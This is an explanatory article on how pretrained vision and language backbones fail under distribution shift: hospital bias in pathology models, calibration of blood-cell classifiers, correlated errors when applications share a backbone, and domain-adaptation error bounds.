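De Jong and colleagues tested ten public pathology backbones on 2,000 patches, covering five types of cancer from five medical centres. The ratios they report range from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, and the other nine did worse than a random arrangement of the patches would. A random arrangement would score about 1, because a randomly chosen neighbour has a 21% chance of sharing a patch's class and the same chance of sharing its centre.

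A linear head could identify the medical centre from a single embedding with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the backbone. Accuracy was lower for identifying the cancer, at 69% to 83%. Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy on both tasks, so some of its accuracy on cancers may have come from recognising centres. The data would have allowed this to some extent, since one of the five centres contributed no liver or stomach cancers, and recognising that centre would have ruled them out.

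To find out whether the centres caused mistakes, de Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the patches closest to it. When it mislabelled a patch, they could see which neighbours had caused the error. They did this for breast and colon cancer, the two types for which they had slides from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, one in five of these misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. The fraction was above one in five for every backbone.

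De Jong and colleagues found that a linear head was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of the centre. This suggests that the head does not fully learn to ignore the features that identify the centre. The evidence is weaker than the count of misleading neighbours, because some patches may be hard for any classifier.

They also consider the objection that a backbone trained without labels is supposed to record whatever differs between images, including stains, and that developers can remove the unwanted information afterwards. They doubt that anyone can remove it cleanly, because hospitals treat different patients, so features that reveal the hospital probably overlap with features that reveal the disease.

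### PathoROB

In June 2026, a larger team that included de Jong and Teuwen published the PathoROB benchmark in *Nature Communications*. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work with the company Aignostics, it contains four datasets with around 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The team tested 20 backbones and found robustness deficits in all of them. A patch's hospital could be predicted from its embedding with 88% to 98% accuracy. In Phikon-v2, patches from one lymph-node dataset grouped by hospital, while in Virchow2 they grouped first by whether the tissue was tumour or normal, and then by hospital.

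BIFOLD also describes a model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. This single case shows how such an error can happen, but not how often. Aignostics has a commercial interest in the PathoROB benchmark because it presents its newer backbone, Atlas 2, as an answer to the trade-offs the benchmark exposed.

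Grisi and colleagues recalculated the index for 20 pathology backbones on PathoROB's lymph-node dataset, Camelyon, which has 20,400 patches from two centres. The values ranged from 0.009 to 0.842, nearly the full possible range. The table lists some of them alongside de Jong and colleagues' ratios, which come from different images.

| Backbone | Slides used in training | Original ratio, five cancer types | Later index, Camelyon |
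|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 6,000 | 0.84 | 0.009 |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.74 | 0.019 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.88 | 0.108 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.93 | 0.515 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 0.93 | 0.751 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 1.2 | 0.806 |
| CONCH | 21,400 | – | 0.662 |
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | – | 0.842 |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | – | 0.013 |

According to BIFOLD, the best results came from larger models trained on more diverse data and from models trained on images and text together. The first six rows fit this pattern well, but the last three show that the number of slides alone is a poor predictor of how well a model does. Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides and ended near the bottom, while CONCH, which was trained on captioned images, did well with about a fiftieth as many slides.

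Grisi and colleagues also included a DINOv2 trained on everyday photographs. Its index was 0.561, higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology backbones, although it was the least accurate at telling tumour from normal tissue. Training on tissue evidently taught many backbones to recognise both tumours and laboratories. Further training raised the index of every backbone in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), by between 0.048 and 0.366.

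### Measuring distance instead of counting

Grisi and colleagues object that the PathoROB index counts neighbours regardless of how close they are, and that it gives one number for a whole dataset, so it can't show which patches are at risk. They also object that it silently drops any patch that has no informative neighbours. On Camelyon, the 11 nearest neighbours of most patches all came from the same class and the same hospital. Only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, depending on the backbone, so two backbones could be scored on largely different sets of patches.

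Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, searches outwards from a patch until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind. If d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from another centre, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same centre, the margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If a tumour patch is at a distance of d_SO = 0.20 from tumours from other hospitals and d_OS = 0.30 from normal tissue from its own hospital, the margin is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.2. The normal tissue is 1.5 times as far away as the tumours. A negative margin means that the patch is closer to the normal tissue, so the hospital affects its position more than the biology does.

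The median margin on Camelyon was positive for 13 of the 20 backbones. It was 0.20 for Virchow2 and −0.44 for Hibou-L. With Hibou-L, a typical patch lay about 2.6 times as far from its own class at the other hospital as from the other class at its own hospital. Every backbone had some patches with a margin of zero or less. Their share was lowest for GenBio-PathFM, at 9.2%, and was 99.3% for Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, but the share was 12.9% for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH.

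The new margin measure adds little for ranking backbones. Its ranking on Camelyon had a correlation of 0.95 with the index's ranking, where 1 would mean identical order. A simple test of how often a patch's hospital can be identified from its nearest neighbours did about as well, with a correlation of −0.94. The margin is more useful for finding the patches on which a given backbone is likely to fail, though Grisi and colleagues have so far used it only to compare models. It also requires someone to label the suspected cause of failure, such as the hospital, in advance.

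### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

An embedding can reveal the hospital without doing any harm, so PathoROB includes an experiment that tests whether a head uses that information. Grisi and colleagues repeated it. They trained linear heads on sets of patches in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly associated, while keeping the number of patches and the share from each class and each hospital constant. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the hospital carries no information about the class and 1 if it determines the class. In the example of the depot and the kitchens, V was 0.8. The test images always had V = 0, so a head that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy.

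Backbones with a higher median margin lost less performance. The rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on two other PathoROB datasets. On hospitals absent from the training data, the correlation fell to between 0.64 and 0.85, as expected, since a new hospital brings difficulties besides the planted association. The older index predicted losses at hospitals in the training data about as well as the margin did.

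A pathologist diagnoses a whole slide rather than a single patch. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) found that combining thousands of patches did not average out the hospital's influence. The study tested six frozen backbones and two ways of combining patches on four two-way diagnoses in skin, breast and lung cancer, each with slides from two centres. In most cases, accuracy fell substantially as V rose.

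Each combination's score is its average accuracy from V = 0 to V = 1, counting both classes equally, so guessing scores 50%. With the simpler way of combining patches, CONCH averaged 85.0% across the four diagnoses and the weakest backbone, Kaiko, averaged 67.3%. These averages also reflect how accurate a backbone was before any association with the hospital, so a low score is not purely due to a lack of robustness.

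The part of the system that an application's developers train themselves also affected the score. On breast-cancer metastases, CONCH scored 79.1% with the simpler method and 66.2% with a transformer that combined the patches. Batch correction, which is meant to subtract each hospital's effect from the embeddings, lowered the score more often than it raised it.

The experiments were small, with only 39 slides in the rarest class, and a dataset in which the hospital fully predicts the diagnosis is an extreme case. Weaker associations between hospital and diagnosis arise easily in practice, for example when a cancer centre supplies most of the malignant slides and a general hospital supplies most of the benign ones.

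### White blood cells

Medical images can also vary with the microscope and the preparation of the sample. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested how such changes affect 15 frozen backbones trained on blood, tissue or everyday images. They trained a linear head on each backbone to recognise five types of white blood cell in single-cell photographs from the Acevedo dataset, then tested it on held-out Acevedo images and three other collections. They measured macro-F1, which balances false alarms against missed cells for each type and averages over the types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

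On Acevedo, all 15 scored between 0.980 and 0.997. The table shows seven of them.

| Backbone | Trained on | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | Everyday images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
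| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | Tissue | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Images and text | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

Sharma and Tapadiva report losses of 34% to 72% on the other collections, though the individual backbone scores in their full table imply a range of 29% to 75%. DinoBloom-L, the best on Acevedo, came tenth on MLL23. They describe MLL23 as the most shifted of the three, but it was the easiest by average score, at 0.55, compared with 0.52 for Matek and 0.35 for Raabin, whose images came from a smartphone and a microscope.

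Although DinoBloom-L fell in the ranking, it was still first on Matek and fifth on Raabin. Its result on MLL23 was partly due to image size, because the test used 224 pixels for every backbone, and at 518 pixels DinoBloom-L would have ranked in the middle. The differences on Acevedo were also so small that first place meant very little. This last point matters most to a developer, because a test on which every backbone scores 0.98 or more doesn't help them choose one. When Sharma and Tapadiva used each of the four collections in turn for training, the best backbone on familiar images lost first place in 8 of 12 transfers.

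Some errors that would matter in a blood count also do not show up in the averages. On MLL23, a head on the medium-sized DinoBloom recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and classified 57% as neutrophils, a different type of white cell. With DINOv2-B, the head recognised 82%. DinoBloom's head confused the cells even though DinoBloom's training images had included MLL23.

DinoBloom had also held up well when Sharma and Tapadiva artificially altered the stain colours, so that kind of test would have missed the problem. A linear classifier could tell the four collections apart almost perfectly from any backbone's embeddings, but the small differences in its accuracy were unrelated to robustness. In Grisi and colleagues' pathology data, by contrast, the rate at which a patch's nearest neighbours revealed its hospital was a good predictor of robustness. A linear classifier can detect the source even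 from a weak signal in the embedding, whereas nearest neighbours reveal it only if it dominates the embedding.

These results don't show that pretrained backbones are worse than networks trained from scratch. Sharma and Tapadiva trained a small network from scratch on Acevedo, and it scored below all 15 backbones on MLL23 (0.255) and Raabin (0.096), although it beat ten of them on Matek.

### Confidence in wrong answers

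A laboratory could cope with a less accurate system if the system's confidence fell along with its accuracy, because staff could then check the doubtful cells. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore measured calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. If a system is 90% sure of every answer and gets 55% right, its ECE is 0.35.

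The average expected calibration error was 0.004 on Acevedo, which is nearly perfect, and 0.348 on the other three collections, where the heads were overconfident. Calibration was usually worst on Raabin, where accuracy was also lowest. A rule that sent only low-confidence cells to a human would have missed many errors.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a head's scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the head less confident without changing any of its answers. Choosing T on Acevedo reduced the calibration error on the other collections only to 0.315, because the head was already well calibrated on Acevedo. Choosing T on labelled images from the new collection reduced the error to 0.070. In a further trial, 32 labelled images were enough to reduce it to 0.088. The head would still misread the same cells, but more of them would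 be passed to a person who could notice the mistake.

### Benchmark errors and patients

Some results from tissue slides are better. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Three of them, including UNI's second version and Virchow, were encouragingly robust, especially when the training set contained a few slides with varied stains. This may be compatible with the PathoROB results, because coping with a new stain is easier than resisting a stain that predicted the diagnosis during training.

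All of these studies measured errors on collected images whose correct labels the researchers already knew. None followed patients or observed harm in clinical use, and the malignant patch that BIFOLD describes came from a benchmark. A review, *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, describes the evidence for pathology backbones as mainly retrospective, with little proof so far of clinical benefit, so both their benefit and their harm to patients remain uncertain. To estimate how often a real product's mistakes would affect treatment, one would have to know how closely hospital and diagnosis were linked in its training data, which the benchmarks set by design, and how often pathologists catch the errors, which the benchmarks don't measure.

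## Do applications that share a backbone fail on the same cases?

A resident who doubts the town's app could photograph the same milk carton with a supermarket's recycling app and compare the answers. The second answer is little help if both apps make mistakes on the same photographs. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether two apps that use DINOv2 tend to do so, even though they start from the same embedding or at least from the same weights.

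### Measuring joint failure

Inaccurate applications will often fail the same person by chance, even if their errors are unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. If F_i = 1 means that application i fails, the measure for k applications is

H = P(F_1 = 1, …, F_k = 1) / [P(F_1 = 1) × … × P(F_k = 1)].

They call this outcome homogenization. Suppose two applications each fail on 10% of people. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 1% of people. If both fail on the same 4% of people, then H, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected under independence, is 0.04/0.01 = 4. A value of 1 means joint failures are as common as independence predicts, and 0 means there are none.

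The applications can perform different tasks on different inputs, as long as the same people use them or are subject to them. An auditor can calculate H from the applications' outputs, without access to their weights. But someone has to link each person's results across several companies, which privacy rules may prevent.

H is a poor measure of how common joint failure is. If two applications each fail on 1% of people, and both fail on 0.2%, H is 20. That is five times the value in the first example, although joint failures are only a twentieth as common.

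An H above 1 doesn't show that sharing caused the joint failures either. Suppose half of all photographs are dark, and each app has a 20% chance of misreading a dark photograph and never misreads a bright one. Two apps with nothing in common would each fail on 10% of photographs and both fail on ½ × 0.2² = 2%, so H would be 2. If each app instead misread half the photographs in the same fifth of the collection and no others, H would be 5. To find the effect of sharing, researchers have to compare applications that share a component with similar ones that don't.

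### Earrings and necklaces

Bommasani and colleagues made such a comparison with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained pairs of models, one to recognise whether a person was wearing earrings and the other to recognise whether the person was wearing a necklace. They used three methods, running each five times: training linear probes on a frozen CLIP, fine-tuning CLIP, and training networks with CLIP's architecture from random weights.

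The networks trained from scratch failed together the most, although they shared no pretrained weights. Probing produced more joint failure than fine-tuning. These results only partly fit the original hypothesis that more sharing produces more joint failure, under which probing should have had the highest H and training from scratch the lowest.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the networks trained from scratch had learned peculiarities of CelebA, the only data they had seen. The CLIP models had also learned from a much larger collection of images and text, which may have kept them from relying on those peculiarities. This explanation, which the experiment did not test, implies that shared training data matter more than shared weights.

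Their experiments with credit and census records give it some support. They trained simple models for separate tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. The models learned either all from the same people or each from different people in the same population. Learning from the same people led to more joint failure in most cases. Error rates were nearly identical, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the difference.

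The CelebA comparison is also narrow. The earring and necklace networks trained from scratch were both trained on CelebA, so the experiment tested the effect of a shared backbone on applications that already shared training data. It does not show what would happen if two companies with separate data both switched to CLIP. The two tasks are also closely related, since long hair or a tight crop can hide both earrings and a necklace.

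There is a geometric reason why two heads on the same frozen backbone need not fail together. Suppose blur moves a photograph's embedding by Δ. The scores of two heads with weights w₁ and w₂ then change by w₁ · Δ and w₂ · Δ. If the weight vectors have length 1 and Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between the two changes is

w₁ · w₂.

Heads for the same task tend to have similar weights, so this product is close to 1 and blur pushes both scores the same way. For unrelated tasks the product may be close to 0, so blur that moves a photograph across one application's decision boundary may not move it across the other's. Their failures are still somewhat correlated, because a photograph whose embedding moves far is more likely to cross either boundary. The town's app should therefore be more likely to fail on the same photographs as another recycling app than on the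 same ones as an earring detector. Fine-tuning weakens the link further because it gives each application its own f′ and Δ, which fits the finding that probing gave more joint failure than fine-tuning.

### The same comparison with text

For language, Bommasani and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, to four classification tasks, including rating film reviews and detecting hate speech. No person appeared in all four datasets, so they could not measure whether the resulting models failed the same people. Instead, they compared groups of texts, sorted by whether they contained more words for women, more words for men, or equal numbers of each.

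The group version of H multiplies the applications' error rates within each group, averages the products over the groups, and divides by the product of the overall error rates. Suppose two applications each have an error rate of 15% for one group and 5% for another group of equal size. The group version of H is

[(0.15² + 0.05²)/2] / 0.10² = 1.25.

Even a threefold difference in error rates therefore produces a value not far above 1. The group version can also miss joint failure completely. If two applications fail on the same half of every group, the group version is 1, but the individual version is 2. In the census experiments, values for racial groups stayed near 1, but values for individuals were consistently higher.

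Probing again produced the most joint failure. Full fine-tuning and BitFit produced about as much as each other, even though BitFit leaves almost all the weights unchanged and should have produced more if the number of unchanged weights were what mattered. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that this number is probably the wrong measure of how much two applications share. The language experiment had no models trained from scratch, so it could not show whether the unexpected CelebA result holds for text.

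### When average error rates move together

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, compared many backbones instead of one. An insurer that covers many applications has reason to ask whether those applications might all perform badly at once.

One study trained a small additional layer on each of eight pretrained image networks for four tasks: recognising everyday objects, types of land in satellite images, handwritten digits and clothing. Each task had 2,000 training images and 500 test images. When the backbone changed, the error rates on the four tasks tended to rise or fall together. For example, two older convolutional networks, VGG16 and VGG19, made fewer errors than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on every task. The same experiment with eight language models gave a similar result for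 three tasks about sentiment and emotion, but error rates for sorting news articles by topic followed a different pattern.

These results show that a backbone that is poor for one task is often poor for others, but not that the tasks fail on the same inputs. The tasks had different test images, and Li and colleagues correlated only the average error rates.

Two tasks' error rates can be perfectly correlated across backbones even when sharing a backbone makes joint failure only slightly more likely. Suppose half of the available backbones have an error rate of 10% on both digits and satellite images, and the other half have 20% on both. The correlation between the two tasks' error rates is then 1. If the errors are otherwise unrelated, two applications that share a randomly chosen backbone both fail on a random digit and a random satellite image with probability (0.10² + 0.20²)/2 = 2.5%. If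 their backbones are chosen separately, the probability is 0.15² = 2.25%. Sharing a backbone therefore makes joint failure only 11% more likely.

In other experiments, Li and colleagues did compare errors on the same inputs, using different models trained for a single task. On small photographs of everyday objects, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Correlations were more widespread among language models fine-tuned on the same financial news. Applications with different backbones can therefore still make correlated errors, particularly if they share training data.

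### Why sharing can add joint failures

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a general inequality for how a shared backbone affects errors on a single input. Let q_B be the probability that an application built on backbone B gets the input wrong. This is a probability because an application's training involves chance, such as which photographs its developers collected. Let m be the average of q_B over all the backbones the developers might have used.

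If the applications' own training runs are independent once the backbone is fixed, then k applications that share backbone B all fail on a given case with probability q_B^k, where q_B is the probability that any one of them fails. The average over possible backbones is E[q_B^k]. If each application instead uses an independently chosen backbone, the probability that all k fail is m^k, where m = E[q_B].

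To compare the two, note that the curve q^k never falls below its tangent at m:

q^k ≥ m^k + k m^(k−1) (q − m).

Averaging both sides over the backbones removes the last term, because the average of q_B is m. What remains is

E[q_B^k] ≥ m^k,

a case of Jensen's inequality. For two applications, the gap between the two sides is exactly the variance of q_B.

Suppose half of the possible backbones give an error rate of 0.2 on a photograph and half give 0. Three applications that share a backbone all fail with probability ½ × 0.2³ = 0.004. With separate backbones, the probability is 0.1³ = 0.001. Sharing makes joint failure four times as likely, and the ratio doubles with every further application. Each application still fails with a probability of 0.1 either way, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

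The effect of sharing a backbone depends on how much the error rate varies between backbones. If every backbone gave an error rate of 0.1 on this photograph, the probability that all three applications fail would be 0.001 with or without sharing. If instead a tenth of the backbones always caused the mistake and the rest never did, applications that share a backbone would all fail with probability 0.1, however many there were. CLIP-blind pairs come close to this second case for heads that receive only the summary vector, and retraining those heads generally cannot correct the errors.

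Real applications may depart from the assumptions in both directions. Applications that also share training photographs have another common source of error. Separately trained backbones are rarely independent, since many learn from overlapping collections of internet images, so using separate ones helps less than the formula suggests.

The CelebA result is consistent with the inequality, which compares one shared backbone with several drawn from the same population, so each application has the same average chance of error in both cases. In the CelebA result, the networks trained from scratch were a different kind of model from those built on CLIP and had their own pattern of mistakes.

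### Correlated errors in language models

Language models provide a much larger sample. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard, two models that both answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

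Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail together. The comparison with random choice also exaggerates the connection between models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and two unrelated models could both choose the same plausible one.

Models that shared components agreed more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common base architecture raised the agreement rate by 7.6 percentage points and a common developer raised it by 6.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers would choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the rate would rise to about 74%, whereas a common developer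 would add only 2 points.

Developers may not know when models are related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were connected. A customer who used both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

Models from different developers can also come to share weaknesses through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that models distilled from the same teacher shared more weaknesses to deliberate attacks than the models they were derived from. The finding may not extend to ordinary errors.

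Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which let them measure joint rejection directly. Twenty language models scored 60 CVs against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore prevented most joint rejections but left far more than independent choices would have. Some of these rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuited to the job.

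### When a better shared backbone helps

One counterargument is that sharing lets every application use the best backbone available. If that backbone makes far fewer errors, the applications could fail together less often, even though a larger share of the remaining errors coincide.

Suppose two applications with separate backbones each fail on 10% of photographs. Both fail on the same 1% of photographs if their errors are independent, or on 2% if dark photographs are hard for both, as in the earlier example. Now suppose both switch to the same, better backbone, and each fails on a smaller share e of photographs. The table shows how low e must be for the switch to make them fail together less often.

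| Overlap after the switch | Joint failure rate | e needed to beat 1% | e needed to beat 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is 4 | 4e² | below 5% | below 7.1% |
| Each app shares 40% of its failures with the other | 0.4e | below 2.5% | below 5% |
| The apps share all their failures | e | below 1% | below 2% |

Even in the easiest case, the better backbone has to remove 29% of the errors. DINOv3's developers report that it made 9% fewer errors than DINOv2 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 37.5% fewer on ObjectNet. A 37.5% reduction would be enough only in the easiest case, and a 9% reduction would not be enough in any of them.

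The overlap may also change as a backbone improves. Suppose two applications share a backbone, each fails on 10% of photographs, and they fail together on 4%. A new version halves each application's errors but corrects none of the photographs that both got wrong. They still fail together on 4%, so H rises from 4 to 16. Kim and colleagues found that accurate language models agree more on wrong answers, which suggests this may be a real risk. An upgrade helps most if it corrects the photographs that every application gets wrong, but the average score can improve even if it doesn't.

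The case for sharing is stronger when errors come from missing training data. Suppose one person in 1,000 uses an unusual kind of wheelchair, and a network recognises it if its training set contains at least one example. A set of 1,000 random people contains no example with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Three companies with separate sets of this size would all miss the wheelchair with probability 0.37³, or about 5%. If they pooled their data to train one backbone, the pool would contain no example with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is also about 5%. Pooling is better here because it cuts each company's chance of failure from 37% to 5% without making it more likely that all three fail.

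Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which separate training has the advantage. They use an earlier theorem about models that fit their training examples perfectly, which assumes that some available model gets every label right. Let n be the number of training examples and d a measure of the model class's flexibility. In the worst case, a single model's expected error is proportional to (d/n) ln(n/d). If developers train one model on each half of the data, the expected rate at which both fail on the same input is at most proportional to d/n. If n is 1,000 times d, ln(n/d) is about 7, so the advantage could be considerable, although the theorem does not specify the constants. The advantage may disappear if no available model gets every label right, because both models might then fail on the same inputs.

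In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, the models' accuracy mattered more than their variety. Firms that used the latest models from five companies hired the best-qualified applicants, as rated by humans, even though those models made more correlated decisions than randomly chosen ones. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model.

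That result concerns the firms' interests. An applicant whom every firm rejects has nowhere else to apply, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that exclusion does the most harm when it is complete. A better shared model could reduce the number of such applicants, but every firm could still reject those who remain. If the firms' errors were independent, each of those applicants would have some chance of an interview.

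## What would a robust backbone have to achieve?

A better shared backbone can reduce joint failures, but it has to be better for every application that shares it. Let T be the set of tasks the backbone should support and S the set of shifts it should withstand. For each task t, developers train a head on ordinary data. Let e_t be that head's error rate on new ordinary data, and e_t,s its error rate under shift s. The backbone is robust for T and S if

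e_t ≤ a_t and e_t,s − e_t ≤ b, for every task t in T and every shift s in S,

where a_t is the highest ordinary error rate that task t can tolerate and b is the largest acceptable increase.

The limit on ordinary error excludes backbones whose error rises little under shift only because it is already high. The limit on the increase applies to each pair of task and shift separately, because an average increase of 2 points over ten tasks could mean an increase of 20 points on one task and none on the others. If developers fine-tune the backbone, they have to test the modified network f′ for each task.

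### Why both sets need names

No backbone could withstand every possible shift. If S contains both the council's old and new rules for drink cartons, any head that classifies a carton correctly under one rule misclassifies it under the other.

Protecting a backbone against one kind of shift can also leave it less protected against another. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that training a network to resist adversarial attacks can make it less robust to distribution shift. A developer who reads only that a backbone is "robust" could therefore choose one that works worse in dark kitchens.

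A claim that a backbone is robust has to specify the tasks, because the same change can be irrelevant to one task and decisive for another. For example, one application might name fruit while another judges whether a banana is ripe. A backbone that ignores colour helps the first application name fruit more consistently when the lighting changes, but it gives a green banana and a yellow one the same embedding.

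Suppose a second backbone does record colour, as a reading that averages −1 for unripe bananas and +1 for ripe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Half the bananas are ripe, and the head classifies a banana as ripe when the reading is above 0. In daylight it is wrong 2.3% of the time. A warm lamp adds 1 to every reading, so the head misclassifies half of the unripe bananas and almost none of the ripe ones, and its error rate rises to about 25%. With the backbone that ignores colour, the head does no better than chance and is wrong 50% of the time in either light. Comparing only the increase in error would therefore favour that backbone, even though its error rate is higher in both lights.

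A third backbone might satisfy both applications by estimating the colour of the lamp from the surroundings, such as a white plate, and correcting for it. It would fail on a close-up that showed only banana skin, because a green banana under a warm lamp and a yellower one in daylight could produce the same pixels. The two applications conflict only to the extent that the backbone can't separate the colour of the object from the colour of the light.

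*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) suggests that pretraining may help with night photographs by supplying features that do not depend on lighting. A backbone that achieved this by discarding colour would fail one of the paper's own test tasks, distinguishing blond hair from other hair.

There is some evidence of conflict between tasks in medicine. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) compared two backbones for prostate MRI scans. The one trained to fill in missing parts of scans helped most with correcting distortions and sharpening images, while the one trained to tell patches of tissue apart helped most with outlining and grading lesions. The backbones also differed in architecture and in how much of each was fine-tuned, so the pretraining objective may not explain the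 whole difference. The study measured accuracy without deliberately introducing distribution shift, but robustness on a task is useful only if the backbone is accurate on that task.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Once the developers have named a task and a shift, they would like to know how large the error could become. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the classic answer for yes-or-no questions. The source domain is the setting that supplies labelled training data, and the target domain is the setting where people use the system. For the town, these could be the depot and residents' kitchens. If H is the set of heads that the developers might train, such as all linear heads, then every head h in H satisfies

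e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here e_T(h) is the head's error rate in the target domain and e_S(h) its error rate in the source domain.

Any two heads disagree on some share of the depot photographs and some share of the kitchen photographs, and half the divergence, ½d, is the largest gap between those shares for any pair of heads. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, e_S(h) + e_T(h), that any single head in H achieves.

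The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the head that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a kitchen photograph, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in kitchens.
2. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement at the depot.
3. Two heads can disagree about a depot photograph only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

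Adding these up gives the bound, since e_S(h*) + e_T(h*) = λ.

Suppose a head is wrong on 5% of depot photographs. The pair of heads whose disagreement rate differs most between the two settings disagree on 4% of depot photographs and 16% of kitchen photographs, so ½d is 12 points. The best joint head is wrong on 2% of depot photographs and 3% of kitchen photographs, so λ is 5%. The first head is then wrong on at most 5 + 12 + 5 = 22% of kitchen photographs.

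Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled photographs, allowing for sample size, but they need labels from the kitchens to estimate λ. Ben-David and colleagues relate a divergence of this type to how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart. If a linear classifier separates equal numbers of photographs from each domain with accuracy A, then ½d for linear heads is at least 2A − 1. If a linear classifier can use a pathology backbone's features to identify which of two hospitals a patch came from with 95% accuracy, ½d is at least 0.9, and the bound permits an error rate above 90%. The bound is then useless as a guarantee, but it still shows which quantities have to be small.

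### When matching the features backfires

A backbone affects all three terms, because the heads receive only embeddings. If it is trained until nobody can tell from an embedding whether a photograph came from the depot or a kitchen, the divergence is zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that this may not be enough, because λ can remain large.

Matching the features can even make λ larger. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with an example in which each input is a single number x:

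- In the source domain, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is yes when x is above −½.
- In the target domain, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is yes when x is below 1½.

The rule "yes if x is between −½ and 1½" is always right in both domains, so λ is 0. A backbone could add 1 to the source inputs and subtract 1 from the target inputs. Both sets would then cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so the divergence would be zero. But the correct answer for any point would be yes in one domain and no in the other, so any head's error rates in the two domains would add up to 100%, and a head that learned the source domain perfectly would always be wrong in the target domain.

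In that example, half the answers are yes in both domains. Zhao and colleagues also proved a result for domains with different class frequencies. Let D_Y measure the difference between the class frequencies in the two domains and D_Z the difference between the distributions of embeddings, both as Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1. If D_Y is at least as large as D_Z, then every head satisfies

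e_S + e_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

The closer the backbone brings the embeddings, the higher this minimum becomes.

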